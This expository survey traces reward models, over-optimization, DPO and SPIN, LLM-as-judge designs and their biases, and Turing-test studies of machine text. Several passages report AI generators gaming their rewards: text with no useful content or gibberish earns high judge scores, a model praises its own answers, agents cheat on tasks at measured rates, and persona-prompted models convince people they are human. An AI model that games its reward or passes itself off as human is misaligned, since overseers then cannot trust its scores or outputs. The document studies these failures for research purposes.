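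InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labelers 69.6% of the time. This is close to the best one could expect, since labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But a reward model that is accurate on average can still make mistakes that a generator can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues took human summaries of embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, though the people who wrote the stories weren't asking for advice. Their smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two thirds of the time.

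### Losing the human mix

A preference reward does not require a model to write the way people do. In the example of brief and long replies, people reply briefly 60% of the time. Suppose a model already matches this, and people shown one reply of each kind choose the brief one 75% of the time. The difference in reward is then log 3, or about 1.1. With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β), as before. At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the odds of a brief reply rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the model replies briefly more than 99.99% of the time.

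A collapse like this is a training failure with a discriminator, but with a reward model it is the correct solution to the training objective, even if the reward model is perfect and there is a KL penalty. A quarter of the choices favored long replies, but the reward model turns that disagreement into a small difference in score, which training then exploits. The labelers see too few answers at a time to notice the lost variety, a problem Hashimoto and colleagues had already described.

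### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of training a generator increasingly hard against one reward model. Labelers liked its summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Measuring this effect, called over-optimization, takes many human judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a model in place of people. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then trained a generator on a smaller model's scores and tracked the gold reward.

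They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the curve was R(d) = d(α − βd) and the KL divergence was log n − (n − 1)/n. They chose this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

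To see the shape of the reinforcement learning curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration:

| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), or 2.72 here. At a divergence of 54.6 the benefit is gone, and further training leaves the model worse than when it started. The smaller reward model's own score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see steady progress.

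Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because the generator moves away from the text that the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favoring length long after it stops helping. Larger reward models were less prone to this decline. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Lowering β in the example by just 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

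More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at about the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It limited how far the generator diverged but didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

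Their formula also suggests how much retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would help. If the generator covers the same distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward rises by βd log k. In the example, four stages would raise the true reward at a divergence of 25 from 0.98 to 4.44. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

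The gold model's scores aren't always sensible either. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a rambling answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiments measure how well the small reward model approximates the gold model, and any difference between the gold model's scores and real people's judgments is an additional error.

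### How far the comparisons can carry a model

Later work extended the result to methods that have no separate reward model. The best-known, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. Since the best policy is proportional to P_ref × e^(r/β), the reward can be written in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( P_new(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the generator directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct alignment methods such as DPO still over-optimize, and that Gao and colleagues' curve fits them when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

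Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of comparison data limits the gain. They model the true rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. Comparisons only give information about the answers they include, and the best of m random draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. They prove that the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K grows roughly as

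√( the smaller of log M and K )

A developer should therefore let the generator move further as the data grows, but only in proportion to log M. Moving it beyond that brings no extra gain and risks over-optimization.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the formula holds exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and didn't train a generator, so the law is less certain to hold for reinforcement learning.

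### SPIN: a discriminator inside the generator

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, used the same rearrangement as DPO to train a model to match example answers. Their method, SPIN, needs no human preferences because it treats each example answer as better than the one the model's previous version wrote for the same prompt.

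The derivation starts with a separate discriminator and then removes it. Let p be the distribution of example answers, q_old the current model and q_new the next one.

1. A discriminator f should score an example answer y above the current model's answer y′. Training minimizes the average of log(1 + e^−(f(y) − f(y′))), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with the example always winning.
2. Given f, the best next generator under a KL penalty of strength λ is proportional to q_old × e^(f/λ).
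3. Solving for f gives f(y) = λ log( q_new(y) / q_old(y) ), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.
4. Putting this into the loss leaves the new model as the only thing to train:

loss = log(1 + e^−λ[ log( q_new(y)/q_old(y) ) − log( q_new(y′)/q_old(y′) ) ])

SPIN's discriminator is the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the old model's. Training makes the example answers more probable relative to the model's own, and the trained model is automatically the best generator for that discriminator. It then writes the losing answers for the next round. SPIN therefore needs neither a policy gradient nor a second network to balance against the generator.

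The process can stop when the model matches the examples. At that point y and y′ come from the same distribution, so f(y) − f(y′) averages zero for any f. The loss is convex, so its average can't be less than its value at zero, log 2, and leaving the model unchanged gives that value. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the model doesn't match the examples, there is some value of λ for which a further change would lower the loss.

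This result identifies the stopping point but doesn't guarantee that training gets there. If each round reached the exact minimum, the next model would be proportional to

q_old × (p / q_old)^(1/λ)

At λ = 1, the wordy model from the earlier example would go from 20% brief replies to 60%, the human rate, in one round. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for most rounds and 5 for the last. A value of 0.1 raises the ratio to the tenth power, so with an exact solution the model would give almost all brief replies after one round and almost all long ones after the next. Real training takes small steps and presumably stops well before these extremes.

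They tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on the same collection of conversations, using 50,000 prompts. The table shows the average over six standard benchmarks, and three of the individual scores:

| Model | Average | Math problems | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| One more pass of supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 | 57.9 |
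| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 | 60.0 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 | 59.3 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 59.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| DPO on 62,000 preferences from GPT-4 | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 | 58.5 |

More supervised fine-tuning on these conversations made the model slightly worse, so the gain came from comparing the examples with the model's own answers. Training longer in the first round didn't improve the model as much as running a second round, which suggests that fresh answers from the model also matter.

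The paper describes the example answers as human, but they came from a collection made with OpenAI's models, so SPIN was teaching a small model to imitate a stronger one. In one published comparison, the starting model was asked how people commute in Southampton and gave precise percentages that it had probably invented. The example answer admitted to having no current data, and after one round of SPIN the model did the same. The benchmarks don't measure how closely the model's writing came to match its examples, and Chen and colleagues didn't report whether a separate discriminator could still tell the two apart.

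Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of example answers limits what SPIN can achieve. The improvement had shrunk to 0.2 points by the fourth round. When they trained the same model with DPO on GPT-4's preferences, its average score rose by another 0.9 points.

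## 2022–2026: language models as judges that supply the reward

GPT-4 supplied the preferences that DPO learned from in that last comparison. A large language model can follow instructions, so a developer can describe a good answer in a prompt and have the model choose which of two answers fits the description better. This requires no human labelers and no training of a classifier beforehand.

According to Gehrmann, researchers introduced AI feedback as a more scalable substitute for human feedback. In the best-known version, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared pairs of answers using written principles, and its choices were used to train a preference reward model. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues used language models to evaluate chat assistants. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) notes that those judges agreed well with people,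 but that their verdicts also depended on the order and length of the answers and on whether the judge had written them. Other developers dropped the separate reward model and used a judge's verdict on each new answer as the reward. This appealed most for tasks without a verifier, such as writing stories and essays.

A prompted judge needs no human text or human choices to learn from, so training depends on what the judge has already learned about good writing, which can be patchy. Gehrmann gave several models the instructions that human annotators had received for checking whether a summary was faithful to its article. The models' answers correlated with the annotators' answers at 0.50 at most, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained on judgments of this kind.

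### Designing a judge

A judge can score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. Scoring takes one call per answer, but whole-number scores produce many ties, and a group of equal rewards gives GRPO no training signal. One solution is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the reward is 7.4. Comparison may suit subjective tasks better, since it's often easier to say which of two poems is better than to score either one, but it takes more calls.

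Developers can also give the judge a rubric that lists what a good answer to the prompt should contain, or a reference answer to check against. Reference answers work for exam questions but not for poems. The judge can also write out its reasoning before it decides.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested most of these choices by training generators on the resulting rewards. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a model in place of people. Their "gold" judge, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights called gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out reasoning first. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters,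 and the gold judge scored what the generators wrote.

In the table, an agreement of 100 means a judge's scores always matched the gold judge's, and 0 means they matched no better than chance.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the generators |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed in the end |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed in the end |
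| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't reliably predict how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the best agreement in the table, but generators trained on it still ended up hacking the reward. Most generators trained on judges without reasoning reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Generators hacked the reward much more when their judges had learned to reason for about 43 tokens than when the judges reasoned for nearly 1,000. Judges that compared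 pairs showed the same difference between reasoning and no reasoning, but training took about six times as long.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one of the generators with high scores in the last two rows and found that text with no useful content was getting favorable verdicts, so the high scores don't show that reasoning judges succeeded. The small judge had learned to reason like the gold judge, so it probably had the same weaknesses, and text that exploited a weakness in one would then exploit it in the other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could define their gold reward as the truth, but treating the gold judge's verdicts as the truth here hid the failure.

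### Writing-Zero

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write, mostly in Chinese, with a judge that compares pairs of answers. The judge is strictly a generative reward model, because they trained it to judge instead of only prompting it. Given a request and two answers, it writes principles for judging answers to that request, then critiques both answers, and then scores each from 0 to 10.

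They built the judge from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model with no instruction training:

1. They selected about 10,000 clear-cut human preferences about writing from a larger collection.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 1,000 of these pairs twice, with the answers in both orders. It gave the higher score to whichever answer came first about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues kept only pairs that it judged correctly both ways, and the base model learned from those critiques.
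3. The judge then practiced with GRPO. It earned +1 for scoring the answer people preferred higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A narrow margin earned less, so correct scores of 7 and 6.5 brought only 0.25.

By this stage the judge had its own position bias, favoring the second answer. Jia and colleagues corrected it by giving less weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge favored and more to those for the other position. For example, if a judge favors the first answer in 60 of 100 cases, its correct verdicts for first answers count 0.8 times as much as usual, and those for second answers count 1.2 times as much.

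The writing model also started from Qwen3-32B-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. Its training method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), replaces GRPO's averaging with comparisons to a single reference answer. The model writes a group of answers to one request, and BRPO picks one at random as the reference. Every answer the judge scores above the reference gets +1, and the rest get −1. BRPO uses these values directly in the policy gradient.

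Suppose there are 16 answers and the reference is the fifth best. Training makes the four better answers more probable and the others less probable. If the reference is the best of the group, all the other answers lose to it, so the comparison barely distinguishes among them. BRPO therefore skips a request when 13 or more of the 16 verdicts are the same. Jia and colleagues considered taking the reference from an earlier round, but the model would soon produce better answers than that reference, whereas one from the current group improves as the model does.

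TextGAIL's discriminator also compared two texts, but one of them was always human. In Writing-Zero the model writes both, so only the judge's preferences move it toward human writing in this stage.

The comparison model was trained with GRPO, using rewards from an ordinary preference reward model, also called a scalar reward model. The table shows scores on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 requests that Jia and colleagues collected. They scored the answers to their own requests with another reward model, trained on human judgments of answers to those requests.

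| Model | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base, pairwise judge (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, pairwise judge (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

After the base model was trained on the scalar reward, much of its output was unreadable gibberish, but it still had the highest WritingBench score in the table. It had also learned to praise its own work. Explanations of how well the answer met the request made up about 22% of its average response, compared with 4% for Writing-Zero.

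Oddly, the scalar reward model was more accurate than the pairwise judge. On a test of preferences about creative writing, the scalar model picked the answer people preferred 64.7% of the time. The pairwise judge did so 57.5% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only a prompt, scored 53.0%.

The experiment doesn't show why Writing-Zero avoided the collapse, because Jia and colleagues changed the judge and the training algorithm together. The human evidence is modest. People compared Writing-R1's answers with the fine-tuned model's on 166 requests and found them better on 47, about the same on 106 and worse on 13. Compared with the version trained on the scalar reward, Writing-R1's answers were judged better 28 times and worse 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues reported no human comparison for Writing-Zero.

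### Several rewards, or a ranking

A single quality score can miss requirements that are easy to state. In *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter model learned to write texts of thousands of words from three rewards:

- **Length.** Another model estimates a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words. Anything in the range earns 1, and a shorter text earns its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would earn 0.5. The reward also falls steadily above the upper limit.
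- **Quality.** A preference reward model trained on human choices about writing gives a score. It is not a prompted judge.
- **Format.** The text has to follow a set structure, and repetition costs points. Without this penalty, the model could reach the target length by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again.

The three rewards come on different scales, and simply adding them would let one swamp the others. Wu and colleagues first compare each reward with the rest of its group, as in GRPO, and then take the average:

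A = (A_length + A_quality + A_format) / 3

During training, the model's Elo rating, a chess-style score based on wins and losses against six other models, rose from 200 to more than 600. Planning before writing raised it to about 1,200, and further pretraining on books, reports and papers raised it to about 1,400. But Qwen2.5-72B judged these contests, and the quality reward was built from the same model, so some of the rise may reflect preferences that the reward and the judge share.

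Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, note that generative judges are good at ranking answers, but GRPO needs a number for each. A common solution is to use the probability the judge gives to "this answer is better" as the reward. When the judge reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before it gives one, so that probability is close to 0 or 1 and is a poor measure of how much better the answer is.

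Their method, ranking-based reward construction, counts wins instead. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. Four answers with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins would get about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 after GRPO's normalization. If the verdicts form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method gives priority to the verdicts with the most votes. In the other version, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers written by a reference model. For 64 answers, comparing all pairs takes 2,016 verdicts, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 512.

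The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 are chat benchmarks judged by language models, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems with known answers.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
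| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

The gain in mathematics is the most convincing, because a model can't raise that score by appealing to a judge's taste. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed anchors give a steadier standard than the model's own changing answers, which is the opposite of Jia and colleagues' reasoning. Both have a point, since a fixed anchor doesn't drift, but once every answer beats every anchor, the rewards are all equal and the model can't learn from them.

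### What judges favor

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured 12 biases in 18 judges. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. To test for length bias, for example, they had a model rewrite the pair so that the worse answer was longer, without changing which was better. They then measured the percentage of the judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The table shows this percentage for five of the judges, all from 2025 or earlier.

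| Judge | Length | Position | Attractive formatting | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 52.8 | 41.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 45.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 7.9 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 9.6 | 22.1 | 10.2 |

Stronger judges did better, but accurate judges weren't always resistant to bias. Two scalar reward models were each right about 83% of the time on the original answers, yet the added features overturned 11% of one's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also notes that reward models favor longer answers, as language-model judges do, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove that bias.

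A judge's preference for its own text is harder to measure, because its own answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is one place. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favored their own answers. Revealing the models' names made the bias slightly smaller, so it can't depend on being told who wrote each answer.

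Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. They tested four older families of open models, and no judge saw its own answers. An answer still got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the others. Familiarity may partly explain this, since the judges gave words in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave words in another family's. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

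A judge's preference for familiar text matters a good deal when the aim is human-sounding writing, because a judge from the generator's own model family may reward the overused text that a discriminator penalizes.

### How training amplifies a bias

A judge's small bias does limited damage in evaluation but can compound in training. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the longer answer's win rate in an evaluation is five percentage points above even. In training, the same bias is part of the reward for every answer and favors length each time. Suppose each update raises the odds of a long answer over a short one by 1%. After 500 updates, the odds are about 145 times what they were, so a model that began with an even mix writes long answers more than 99% of the time.

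Random errors don't build up like this, because they favor one kind of answer in one update and another kind in the next. This may explain why a judge that was right only 57.5% of the time trained a better writer than a scalar reward model that was right 64.7% of the time. The most important factor is whether the mistakes have a pattern that the generator can learn.

Position bias is often large, but it is less dangerous in a reward than its size suggests, because the generator can't choose where its answer appears. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise. The generator does control length, formatting and self-praise, so it can produce as much of them as the judge will reward. It can also find weaknesses that no bias test has covered as its output shifts toward the kind of unfamiliar text that causes over-optimization with trained reward models.

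Finished models still differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures come from agents tested after training, so they don't measure how often a generator exploits a judge during training.

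### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to evaluate the generator with a different judge from the one that trained it, though this only helps if the two judges have different weaknesses. It worked for Liu and colleagues when the training judge didn't reason, because the gold judge's falling scores exposed the hacking. It failed for the generators trained with reasoning judges. One such generator, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, was also tested on a public benchmark with different requests, pairwise comparisons and GPT-4.1 as the judge. In creative writing it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. In a second failure of this kind, WritingBench gave gibberish a high score.

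Using several judges, or asking one judge several times, reduces random error. With eight votes instead of one, Jia and colleagues' judge improved from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing, and in *RRC* eight votes raised AlpacaEval2 scores by up to two points. But repeated votes don't remove a judge's consistent biases. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from different model families, which should dilute each model's preference for its own text. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel from an even balance of families altered 18.5% of outcomes. Neither study trained a generator on a panel's verdicts.

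Even a mixed panel can't average out a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of how verbose other models were had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with only 0.44 for people's ratings. Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they match human judgment. In Gehrmann's test of summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, while the human annotators agreed 73% of the time. Yet both models matched the annotators less well than the older trained model did.

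Human checks have caught outright failures most reliably. Liu and colleagues found the empty outputs by reading them, after two capable judges had rated them highly. People are less useful for judging small differences in quality. When two trained researchers labeled 400 pairs for Awuni and colleagues, they agreed on only 266, and most of the comparisons between Writing-R1 and its rivals were ties. A developer can therefore learn a lot from reading a modest sample, but needs many more judgments to measure a slight improvement.

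The last option is to change the judge once its weaknesses are known. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the outputs they had found, but the judge still failed to catch them. Zhou and colleagues retrain the judge on pairs in which the worse answer has an added feature, such as extra length or a confident tone. They report that this reduces bias and largely preserves accuracy. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method, with a mathematical guarantee, for limiting the effect of a bias on the results without retraining. The adjusted rankings kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals. The guarantee covers biases that someone can measure, and a generator in training may learn to exploit others. Retraining the judge on the generator's latest text, as with a co-trained discriminator,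 would at least give it examples of those exploits, but neither Zhou's method nor Feuer's does this.

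## 2023–2026: how well people, models and detectors recognise machine text

Training that rewards text for passing as human can correct only the flaws its judge detects. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often ordinary people, chatbots and detectors (classifiers trained to spot machine text) can tell machine text from human writing. People do no better than chance, and sometimes worse, in short chats with a well-prompted model, but the best detectors are far more accurate.

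### People as judges

Human-or-machine guessing games became popular soon after ChatGPT's release. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a model.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used Turing's own arrangement, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and an AI at the same time and then has to pick the person. This avoids a problem with tests where judges meet one partner at a time, since those judges can do badly just by calling everyone human. The conversations took place on a split screen and lasted at most five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of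 California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each spent four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

Some of the models got a plain prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human, along with the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so a typical prompt might do worse. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators could recognize a weak opponent.

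The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

More time didn't help interrogators much. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games, in which people exchanged nearly three times as many messages. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

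The students did better than the Prolific participants against every system, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life. But shared culture doesn't reliably help judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to reveal the model. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 47% of the time, wrong 44%, and undecided in the rest.

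People still recognise machine text well when its style is obviously odd. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people joined chat rooms that mixed humans and AI agents. The agents' messages were more than three times as long as the humans', and people could identify the agents with high confidence.

### When judges prefer the machine

Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation as the human half the time, so GPT-4.5's rate of 73% means that they noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

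Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or clashes with their idea of an AI. These ideas can be wrong. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a large experiment with a similar result for another old chatbot, BlenderBot. People who read finished conversations judged 64% of those between two humans to be human. Antipov (2026) reports in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* that the figure was 67% when BlenderBot talked with another AI.

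Jones and Bergen argue that a rate above 50% needn't mean a model has failed to be indistinguishable from people, because real people also differ in how human they seem. A charming person might beat most other people at this game and would still be human. That is a fair reply about a single game, but GPT-4.5 played the same young introvert in every game, while the human witnesses were a varied group. Like the earlier example of a model that always replies briefly, it kept producing one kind of text that judges accept. No interrogator could have noticed the repetition, because each met this version of GPT-4.5 only once. Jones and Bergen add that people might have matched its score if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

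The interrogators paid much more attention to manner than to ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by pointing to the witness's style, such as a typo. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models have read so many descriptions of them. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tricks worked or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

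### Chatbots as judges

*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reported that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The underlying study appears to be *When machines judge humanness*, which also reports seven judges and three correct identifications, but a total of 238 tests. The 98 may be the tests in which the participant was an AI.

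The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each asked a hidden participant up to ten questions of its own choosing, then gave a verdict and a probability that the participant was human. Some participants were people, and the others were language models given minimal or more structured instructions. On average, the judges gave the people a 78% chance of being human and the language models an 88% chance.

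So the judges had a strong tendency to call everyone human. AI judges of spoken conversation often do the same. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine of them averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people, and several labeled most dialogues as human. This tendency would do little harm in training if it raised every score equally. More seriously, the seven chatbots rated AI participants above people, so a generator trained on their scores could increase its reward by writing like a language model. They based their verdicts mostly on whether the participant's personality and emotions seemed authentic, and a language model can describe both fluently.

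Earlier models had also done badly. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who hadn't taken part judged transcripts of Turing tests. All three groups were less accurate than the original interrogators, and their overall accuracy was below chance. Recognising a machine may be harder from a transcript than by asking one's own questions, and a judge that supplies a reward usually reads finished text.

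Newer models are much better than older ones at telling humans from machines in conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, GPT-5.5 76% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 40%. Because the models had to choose between two conversations, they could not gain or lose by calling everyone human.

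The persona prompt undid most of this improvement:

| Judge | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| People | 69% | 40% |

A few lines of instruction therefore reduced the accuracy of two strong judges from nearly perfect to a little above chance. Even these figures may overstate the judges' ability. Hager and colleagues point out that both judges are newer than the AI witnesses and may have been trained on text from those witnesses.

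### What detectors can see

GPTZero, a commercial detector, did best on the same conversations. It picked the right witness 89% of the time when it was given only the witnesses' messages, and the persona prompt made little difference. Its accuracy fell to 77% when it classified conversations one at a time.

People respond to tone and personality, which a persona can change. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as instead using the probability that a language model would write each token given the preceding tokens. Text made up of likely tokens probably came from a model. Slang can make the writer sound like a teenager while the pattern of probabilities stays much the same.

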